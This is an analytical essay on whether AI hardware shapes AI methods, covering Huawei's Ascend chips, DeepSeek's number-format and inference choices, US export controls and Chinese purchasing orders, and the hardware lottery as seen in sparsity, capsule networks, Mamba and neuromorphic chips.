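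Huawei's Atlas 950 system can join up to 8,192 chips, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). If each chip has the Ascend 950DT's 144 gigabytes of memory, a full system would hold nearly 1,200 terabytes. In autumn 2026, Huawei advertised a "new computing architecture" that it said makes a million processors work as one, in a press release linked by ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

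China's purchasing orders are a weak explanation for this difference in system design. Huawei needs so many chips because US controls prevent it from using the best foreign factories and limit the equipment that Chinese factories can buy. It also had years of experience with telecom networks. Google, under no such pressure, had already linked 4,096 TPUs into one system with optical switches, and Nvidia is connecting more GPUs with each generation. Larger fast networks suit mixture-of-experts models on any chip, so the industry would probably have moved toward them anyway.

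### DeepSeek's adaptation to domestic chips

DeepSeek is the most useful company for tracing an influence on AI models because it publishes technical details. In August 2025 it announced that it had trained its V3.1 model with a number format called UE8M0. Its official account on the messaging service WeChat commented that the format was meant for domestic chips that would soon be released.

UE8M0 stores the scaling factor that a block of 8-bit numbers shares, and it can represent only whole powers of two. If the largest number in a block is 1,000 and the 8-bit format reaches only 448, the ideal factor is about 2.23, but the smallest UE8M0 factor that is large enough is 4. Because 4 is a whole power of two, the chip can apply it by adding 2 to each number's exponent instead of multiplying.

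DeepSeek's own statements confirm both the format and the reason for it, so this is good evidence that expected Chinese hardware affected how the company trained a model. The effect was small, though. A group of chip and software companies including Nvidia and AMD had published the same scaling format in 2023, and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs support it. The choice suited Chinese chips without making the model less suited to American ones, and nothing suggests that it gave the model new abilities.

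The evidence about training on Ascend is weaker. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Ascend chips. The attempt reportedly failed despite help from a team of Huawei engineers, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training while using Ascend for inference. DeepSeek has not confirmed this. Its technical report on V3 names Nvidia's H800 as the training chip, which is consistent with the story, but does not mention a failed attempt. If the account is right, government encouragement delayed the model but did not change what kind of model it was.

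DeepSeek's later purchases fit that account. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference, although Huawei designed the chip for training as well. Delivery could take more than a year. According to Huawei, the 950DT has half the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, so the order amounts to about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Google received twelve times as many H100-equivalents in TPUs in the last quarter of 2025.

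In 2026 DeepSeek also began to help other users of Huawei's chips, releasing software components for Ascend in late September. Its technical report on V4 describes tests of its method for exchanging data among the model's experts on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. DeepSeek says it expects to cut the price of V4-Pro sharply once large Ascend 950 systems arrive, and CBINEWS reports that DeepSeek and Huawei will define such a system together, with long texts as a priority. Cheaper processing of long texts could favour some uses of AI over others. But DeepSeek would have wanted it on any hardware, and here DeepSeek is influencing Huawei at least as much as Huawei is influencing DeepSeek.

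### Other models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, from 2025, is the clearest example of a model designed around its hardware. Huawei trained it on about 4,000 Ascend chips. In an ordinary mixture of experts, three of a token's eight experts might sit on the same chip, and the other chips would have to wait for it. Pangu Pro divides 64 experts into eight groups, places the groups on different chips and picks one expert from each group for every token, so every chip gets the same amount of work. However, this means the model cannot always use the eight most suitable experts. An anonymous analysis alleged that the model had reused weights from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied.

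Uneven work is also a problem on GPUs, so developers who use them could adopt this grouping too. But in Pangu Pro, a Chinese accelerator affected the structure of a model, which is a larger influence than affecting a number format.

The speech-technology company iFlytek has trained language models on Ascend chips. China Telecom said in 2024 that it had trained a language model with more than 100 billion parameters entirely on domestic chips, and Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had done so with GLM-Image, an image generator. Z.ai's new data centre is also meant for training and is already partly in use, according to ServerNews' *Z.AI построила гигантский ИИ ЦОД исключительно на китайских ускорителях* (2026). Training on Chinese chips is therefore possible, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models in July 2026, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia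 still rules frontier training* (2026).

### Separating Chinese orders from American controls

American controls and Chinese orders both reduce Nvidia's sales in China, and each government reacts to the other, so the effects of the two policies are hard to separate. A company that expects either government to tighten its rules may switch to Huawei's Ascend chips before the rules change. American controls also limit how many chips Huawei can make. A buyer might obey an order to choose Ascend and then wait a year for delivery, in which case sales figures would understate the order's effect.

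The periods when the two governments pulled in opposite directions are the most informative.

| Period | United States | China | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Blocks Nvidia's best chips, then the weaker versions made for China | No general restriction | Only the US restricts |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a still weaker chip | No general restriction | Only the US restricts |
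| July to September 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Discourages companies from buying it | Opposite |
| November 2025 | Still blocks Blackwell | Bans foreign chips from new state-funded data centres | Same |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | Allows the H200 | Holds back imports | Opposite |
| July and August 2026 | Licenses up to 100,000 H200s per company | Admits small batches | Opposite |

*Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August 2026. Together they had up to 180,000 fewer than Washington allowed, a gap that American controls cannot explain. In 16-bit arithmetic, 180,000 H200s equal about 230,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 40% of Huawei's shipments in the first half of the year. Chinese restrictions probably account for only part of the gap, because a licence sets a maximum and the two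 companies might have ordered fewer, but their effect was evidently substantial. The absence of Blackwell chips is mainly due to the United States.

Cambricon's revenue rose from about 65 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 2.9 billion in the first half of 2025. This growth came before Beijing's order on state-funded data centres and its campaign against the H20, so American export controls, or the expectation of more, are the more likely cause, although Chinese state bodies had been encouraging domestic purchases for years.

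Comparing companies also helps separate the effect of China's orders from that of American restrictions. The United States placed Huawei and iFlytek on its Entity List in 2019 and added Z.ai in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to sell them American technology. All three would have had strong reasons to train on Chinese chips without any order from Beijing. Beijing is more likely to have influenced China Telecom, which the state owns, but that company faces other American restrictions.

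The 30% rule could support a stronger test, similar to the study of US Air Force contracts. Data centres that were 25% and 35% complete in November 2025 were probably much alike, but the rule automatically required only the first group to remove foreign chips. Researchers could compare the chips each group installed. They would need project records that the government has not published, and would have to check whether developers had exaggerated their progress to escape the rule.

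Chinese regulators have told companies that they may send Nvidia's H200 chips to Hong Kong, so the pressure to buy domestic chips is weaker there. If companies chose Huawei's Ascend chips for data centres outside the mainland when they could get Nvidia's at a similar price, Huawei would have customers whose purchases did not depend on Beijing's orders.

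## Evidence that hardware changes which AI methods and capabilities advance

Many Chinese buyers have switched from GPUs to different accelerators but still run largely the same models. Hardware changes the direction of AI only if some methods or capabilities advance faster, relative to others, than they would have on GPUs. The evidence comes from the history of neural networks, tests of different model designs on different chips, and comparisons of leading models.

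### The hardware lottery as an argument

Sara Hooker, then at Google, set out the idea of the hardware lottery in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). The argument has four steps:

1. Researchers can judge a method only by how it performs on the hardware and software they can get.
2. Chip companies design for established commercial uses, because a new chip takes years to develop and has to stay useful for several more.
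3. Methods that suit those chips improve faster and attract more users, which gives companies a reason to keep making the same kind of chip.
4. A method can therefore win because it fits the hardware, even if another would have been better on different hardware.

Evidence that a method runs slowly on GPUs supports the account of how chips and methods reinforce each other, but does not show that the method would have been better on another chip. Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to model.

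Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until the early 2010s. Ordinary processors were slow at matrix multiplication, partly because data had to pass through a narrow channel to memory, whereas GPUs happened to do it well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

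Besides suitable hardware, researchers lacked large collections of labelled images and some of the techniques that make deep networks trainable. Faster microprocessors might also have ended the delay eventually, even without GPUs. Hooker estimates that microprocessors improved about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, or 26% a year. At that rate, they would take about 15 years to match a GPU that trained networks 30 times as fast. The history is therefore strong evidence that hardware affected when neural networks succeeded, but weaker evidence that the wrong hardware can exclude a good method permanently.

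### Capsule networks

In an ordinary image-recognition network, each artificial neuron produces one number, which might represent how strongly an edge or an eye is present. A capsule network uses small groups of numbers instead, so it can also represent a feature's position and angle. Its designers hoped it would recognise objects from unfamiliar viewpoints.

Where an ordinary neural network multiplies one number by one weight, a capsule network might multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications. GPUs have plenty of arithmetic units for this, but their speed depends on kernels, which are routines that engineers have tuned by hand for common operations. In 2019, nobody had written good kernels for capsule networks.

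Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google reported in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019) that capsule operations ran reasonably well on general-purpose processors but poorly on GPUs and TPUs. The best workaround was to build them from operations that the standard AI libraries already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. A whole model needs many kernels, and tools that generate new ones automatically gave mixed results. One tool found a kernel faster than hand-written GPU code after searching for 17 minutes, but an hour-long search for an ordinary image operation produced a kernel eight times slower than the best available.

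Much of the problem was thus in the software, and better compilers might have helped capsule networks without a new chip. It is also unclear whether the field missed much. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) examined five components that distinguish capsule networks from ordinary convolutional ones and rejected the common belief that the capsule design copes better with altered images. Capsule networks did run badly on the available systems, but their design may not have been good enough to succeed on better ones.

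### Why skipping zeros often saves no time

Sparsity allows a more direct test, because researchers can measure both how fast a sparse model runs and how good it is. Many weights in a trained network matter little, and pruning sets them to zero. If half the weights are zero, the chip needs only half the multiplications. In unstructured sparsity, the zeros can fall anywhere, so the software can remove the least useful weights.

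The difficulty is keeping track of which weights remain. Removing half the weights from the earlier 8,192 by 8,192 table reduces its size from 134 million bytes to 67 million, but storing a two-byte position for each remaining weight brings the total back to 134 million. A map with one bit for each place in the table needs only about 8 million bytes, but the chip has to decode it before multiplying.

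Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* that no earlier GPU kernel beat ordinary dense multiplication when about half the weights were zero. Tensor cores cannot skip zeros in arbitrary places, so the slower general-purpose cores have to decode where the zeros are, and they cannot keep up on a GPU with fast memory.

Nvidia's tensor cores can skip zeros in one regular pattern, with two zeros in every group of four weights. *SlideSparse* (2026) tested this pattern on an Nvidia A100 with a language model of a billion parameters and measured a speedup of 1.16 times for batches of 64 tokens and 2 times for batches of 8,192. But the pattern harms the model more than pruning without a fixed pattern, because it sometimes forces the software to remove a useful weight and keep a useless one. The table shows Lu and colleagues' results for a Llama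 model with 7 billion parameters and one pruning method. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Weights removed | Where the zeros fall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.47 |
| 50% | Anywhere | 6.88 |
| 50% | Two in every four | 11.3 |
| 60% | Anywhere | 10.4 |
| 70% | Anywhere | 68.8 |

The model with 60% of its weights removed without a fixed pattern is slightly better than the one with 50% removed in the pattern that suits the GPU, so in this case the GPU is better suited to the worse method.

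Other hardware can speed up models pruned with the better method, unstructured pruning, which removes weights without a fixed pattern. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) reports that, on a general-purpose processor, a similar model ran 1.8 times as fast as its dense version with half its weights removed, and 3.3 times as fast with 80% removed. A GPU running the dense model may still be the fastest choice. Cerebras has also designed hardware to exploit unstructured zeros.

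Software has begun to narrow the speed gap between unstructured sparse and dense multiplication on GPUs. Lu and colleagues move surplus weights into empty places in the two-in-four pattern, so that tensor cores can handle nearly all of them. Theirs was the first method to beat dense multiplication on an H100, but it does so only when the model is writing an answer and is still slower when the model processes a long prompt. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) presents GPU kernels for unstructured sparsity in the signals between neurons, rather than in the weights.

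Researchers can also arrange the zeros in blocks. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) reports a test in which a layer with 95% zeros ran 1.49 times as fast as a dense layer when the blocks were 16 by 16, and 2.33 times as fast when they were 64 by 64. In 2020 Hooker thought it reasonable to predict that the next few generations of chips, or specialised kernels, would correct the bias against unstructured sparsity. Six years later, programmers have partly corrected it, and many researchers have instead adapted their methods to the chip.

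### A cost for interpretability

Sparsity may affect how easily people can understand a model, as well as its speed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI in which as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted text equally well. For the quotation-mark task, the researchers could explain the whole mechanism with 12 nodes and 9 connections.

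But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense models, and therefore unlikely to reach the abilities of leading models. Hardware is part of the reason. A chip that skipped every zero without overhead could avoid most of the multiplications when running the trained model. It would help less with training, because the method calculates updates for all the weights, including those currently at zero, to decide which to keep. Many neurons also stop contributing during training, and no chip would fix that problem.

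This is one of the clearer cases in which different hardware might favour AI that people can understand better. The evidence is limited to small models and simple tasks, and nobody has shown that a suitable chip would make the method practical at a larger scale.

### Mamba and the limits of recurrent models

Most language models are transformers. When a transformer generates a token, it reads stored data for every earlier token, so the computation per token grows as the text gets longer. A recurrent model instead keeps a fixed-size summary, called its state, and updates it after each token. This reduces the computation needed for long texts, but older recurrent models were slow to train on GPUs because each update depended on the result of the previous one.

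Some updates don't have to be computed one after another. Suppose a model halves its state and adds 3 at the first token, then halves it and adds 4 at the second. Together, the two updates turn a starting state *h* into *h*/4 + 5.5. One unit on the chip can work out this combined rule before *h* is available, while other units combine the third and fourth updates, the fifth and sixth, and so on. The chip then combines the results in pairs, and repeats this until it has processed all the tokens. This method, called a parallel scan, can process 1,024 tokens in about 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. It works for simple multiplication and addition, but if the model applies a curved function to its state after each update, the updates no longer combine into such a simple rule.

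*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) presents a recurrent model that can retain information selectively, for example by keeping a name and ignoring a filler word. Earlier models of this type could not do this because they used the same update rule for every token. However, the fixed rule let a GPU replace the recurrence with a convolution, which is fast to compute. Mamba's update rule depends on the token, so the model cannot use the convolution.

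For Mamba, Gu and Dao used a parallel scan and changed where the GPU keeps the state. If the state holds 16 numbers for each number in the input, writing it to main memory after every token would move 16 times as much data as the input contains. Mamba expands the state only in the small, fast memory on the chip and writes the results to main memory. This made it up to three times as fast on an A100 as earlier methods. Mamba generated text with five times the throughput of similar transformers, and its version with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

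Mamba made a method that had run badly on GPUs competitive without a new chip, so a poor fit with existing hardware does not always rule a method out. Hardware still limited the design, however, because Gu and Dao had to choose a kind of recurrence that GPUs could run quickly. Other kinds remain difficult. According to *M²RNN* (2026), recurrent models with nonlinear updates must still process a sequence step by step, and they waste part of the GPU's matrix units unless the GPU processes at least 16 sequences at a time, but large models seldom leave enough memory for that.

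Choosing transformers or models like Mamba over general recurrent models may mean a real loss of ability. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) cites theoretical work which, under widely believed conjectures, places transformers and Mamba-like models in a weaker class. A typical task that separates the two classes is tracking several objects through a long series of swaps. A transformer can often get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, but this requires more computation at inference.

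General recurrent models also have weaknesses that hardware does not explain. They compress everything they have read into a fixed-size state, so they are worse than transformers at retrieving a detail from earlier in a text, as *M²RNN* reports. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) describes methods that run these models in parallel with exactly the same results. These methods reduce the models' hardware disadvantage but leave all their other weaknesses, including learning signals that fade or grow out of control during training.

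### Tests on neuromorphic chips

Mamba and pruned transformers are still fairly close to what GPUs do well. Neuromorphic chips are much less like GPUs, and among them Intel's Loihi 2 has the best evidence for language models. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurrent model with 370 million parameters adapted for the chip. The model's weights take only three values, equivalent to −1, 0 and 1, so the chip can add or subtract instead of multiplying. The table gives results for one user and a sequence of 500 tokens.

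| Model | Chip | Tokens a second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-value recurrent model | Nvidia H100 | 13.4 | 10.1 joules |
| Transformer of the same size | Nvidia H100 | 22.4 | 5.5 joules |
| Three-value recurrent model | Intel Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 0.4 joules |

The recurrent model is slower than the transformer on the GPU, but on Loihi 2 it is faster than both models are on the GPU. Abreu and colleagues did not run a transformer on Loihi 2, so the results cannot show that the chip changes which model is better, although the pattern looks like the hardware lottery. The Loihi 2 figures are also preliminary estimates.

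The GPU results are also surprisingly slow. At two bytes per parameter, each model takes up 740 million bytes, which an H100 can read about 4,500 times a second. The transformer's 22 tokens a second is only 0.5% of that limit, so software overhead probably took up most of the time. An H100 also normally serves many users at once. The H100 processed long prompts much faster than Loihi 2, at up to 84,600 tokens a second against 6,632.

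The recurrent model scored lower than the transformer of the same size, averaging 39.6% on six language tests compared with 41.1%. Qwen2, a somewhat larger transformer, averaged 51.1%. Abreu and colleagues expect better training to close much of the gap with Qwen2.

Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, trained the same model so that about 80% of its multiply-and-add steps involved a zero. Loihi 2 can skip these steps and does not send zeros between chips. Richter and colleagues project 224 tokens a second, 5.4 times the dense model's speed, with a small loss of accuracy. They calculated this figure by multiplying the dense speed by 5, because only a fifth of the arithmetic remains, and by about 1.07 for the reduced traffic between chips. They did not run the sparse model on Loihi 2, where other delays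 might reduce the gain.

*SymbolicLight V1* (2026) gives a more complete comparison. It tests a spiking language model, whose neurons exchange brief pulses, against a version of GPT-2, an early transformer. The models are similar in size, with 194 million and 201 million parameters respectively. On a GPU, GPT-2 generated 91.5 tokens a second and the spiking model 22.8, a fourfold difference. GPT-2 ran 3.7 times as fast on the GPU as on a general-purpose processor, while the spiking model ran only 1.15 times as fast. On the general-purpose processor, GPT-2 must therefore have been only about 1.2 times as fast as the spiking model. Hardware accounts for most of the gap on the GPU, although GPT-2 was faster on both processors. Neither model ran on a neuromorphic chip.

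Much of the research on spiking networks does not test them on hardware. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) notes that studies in the field typically calculate theoretical energy use from operation counts. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) treats its own energy estimates as a proxy because they leave out costs that could dominate on a real chip. Such costs can be large. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports a test of one small network on SpiNNaker2, a GPU and an ordinary processor. The researchers expect SpiNNaker2's advantage in energy and response time to persist, but loading the network onto it took ten to a hundred times as much energy as loading it onto the other two.

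The most systematic comparison, *Hardware-Algorithm Co-Optimization of Early-Exit Neural Networks for Multi-Core Edge Accelerators* (2025), evaluated five network designs on eight configurations of small accelerator chips for portable devices, all with equal budgets for arithmetic and memory. No configuration was best for every network. A company that had already chosen its chip would therefore have a reason to favour some networks over others. Nobody has run a similar study at the scale of large language models, so it is unclear whether this applies to them.

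### Leading models on different chips

Another way to test hardware's influence is to compare the best models, which companies have developed using different chips. Google trains Gemini on its TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia GPUs for Claude, and OpenAI has trained its GPT models mainly on Nvidia GPUs. Companies rarely publish the exact mix of chips used for a particular model.

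The resulting models are close in ability. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it later that month. OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra had scored 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 represented only about four months of progress. Google's Gemini 4 belongs to the same leading group.

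If the differences between these chips strongly affected what AI could do, the models would probably differ more, and for longer. The comparison is loose, though, because the companies hire from one another, read the same research and train on similar text, all of which could make their models alike. Anthropic also uses a mixture of chips, so it is difficult to attribute any particular strength of Claude to one of them.

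Supporters of the hardware lottery can fairly reply that these chips are too similar to test the idea. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two Google DeepMind researchers, argue on the blog Computer Architecture Today that all the main AI accelerators favour matrix multiplication. Researchers therefore turn each new problem into a series of these multiplications, which existing chips and compilers run quickly. The transformer fits this account, since the Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 gave faster parallel training as one of its main advantages over recurrent models.

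The similarity of Claude, Gemini and GPT therefore suggests that replacing GPUs with TPUs or Trainium chips has little effect on the direction of AI. It provides almost no evidence about analogue chips, neuromorphic chips or chips designed for unstructured sparsity, because nobody has trained a leading model on any of them.

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also present the opposing view, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that the methods which make best use of growing computing power eventually win. On this view, deep learning succeeded because it kept improving as computers grew more powerful, and a common kind of hardware lets ideas compete on more equal terms. But researchers can only see a method improve with more computing power if they have enough hardware that suits it. Sutton's lesson therefore better explains why dense networks beat rivals that ran on the same machines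 than why methods that never had a suitable machine are absent.

### Steering and acceleration

A new chip can speed up the development of all AI capabilities, or it can change AI's direction by speeding up some more than others. Most alternative accelerators on sale offer faster or cheaper inference, which could do both.

A chip that makes it cheaper for AI models to write text would give companies a reason to use long reasoning more often and to train models that benefit from it. Suppose solving a hard mathematical problem and sorting long documents cost the same, but writing out the reasoning accounts for 90% of the cost of the first task, while writing accounts for only 10% of the second. If a new chip makes writing ten times cheaper and changes nothing else, the mathematical problem will cost 19% of what it did, and sorting the documents 91%. Cheap inference also makes it practical to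 run many AI agents on the same problem and keep the best result.

The effect would probably spread beyond mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task and the developer trains it on the ones that succeed, so cheaper text generation lowers the cost of training too. Companies also use reasoning models and agents to write software and carry out AI research. A chip that at first favours long reasoning may therefore eventually advance almost all AI capabilities, including those that need little reasoning.

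To find steering in the data, researchers would have to compare how quickly different abilities improve. If fast inference chips raised scores equally quickly in reasoning, vision and speech, that would be acceleration. If reasoning improved faster than vision and speech only at companies that used the chips, that would be some evidence of steering, although those companies might have bought the chips because they had already decided to focus on reasoning.

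The falling cost of AI is a poor measure of either effect. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, costs fall a thousandfold in about 2.7 years. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, dropping 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

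These figures mix several causes. The price of an answer depends on how many operations the model performs, how much each operation costs, and how much profit the seller takes. Better training methods let a smaller model reach the same score with fewer operations. Better software keeps the chip busy, and newer chips make each operation cheaper. If hardware reduced costs by a factor of 1.4 a year, everything else would account for a factor of about 9. This division is artificial, because some savings need both new hardware and new methods. A 4-bit number format, for example, saves money only if the chip supports it and the developer has found a way to keep the model accurate.

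At a rate of progress of 13-fold a year, a chip that made inference ten times cheaper would be worth about 11 months of progress, and one that made it twice as cheap would be worth about three. The chip would keep that lead only if later software improvements reached it as quickly as they reached GPUs. ARIA's goal is to reduce the hardware cost of training, rather than inference, a thousandfold, but the baseline for that cost is also falling.

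### Should governments try to steer?

Hooker wants public and private funders to give sustained support to hardware without an immediate commercial use, including analogue, optical and neuromorphic chips. Hooker mentions a $1.5 billion DARPA programme but warns that even sums of this size may be far too small, because hardware based on new materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop. The essay's cheaper recommendations include better programming languages, which could let researchers move a method between chips without rewriting it, and simple tools that could show how the same algorithm performs on several kinds of hardware.

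Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg see merit both in supporting many kinds of machine, with universities in the lead, and in making the successful kind cheaper for everyone. As a compromise, they suggest making existing accelerators more flexible, as Nvidia did when it made GPUs programmable. This would help methods that need a few unusual operations more than those that need a completely different arrangement of memory and arithmetic.

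Hooker's own history of AI hardware contains one of the best arguments for sceptics of public investment. The AI computers that governments funded in the 1980s, such as the Connection Machine and Japan's Fifth Generation machines, mostly favoured logic programming, while the hardware that made neural networks practical came from the video game market.

Governments need not leave the choice to companies, which did not foresee the result either. But the history suggests that governments should pay for cheap tests of many methods before paying for a chip that suits one of them. A public laboratory could give teams working on sparse, recurrent and spiking models the same budget and programming help, on both GPUs and alternative chips. Some methods would turn out to need only better software, as Mamba did. If a method performed well on an unusual chip and poorly on a GPU despite equal effort,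 officials would have a much stronger reason to fund the hardware.

Governments may also have reason to steer AI towards models that people can understand, since much of the benefit goes to others besides the company that pays for the work. A government could make interpretability the goal of a competition and let engineers propose the chip, the training method or both.
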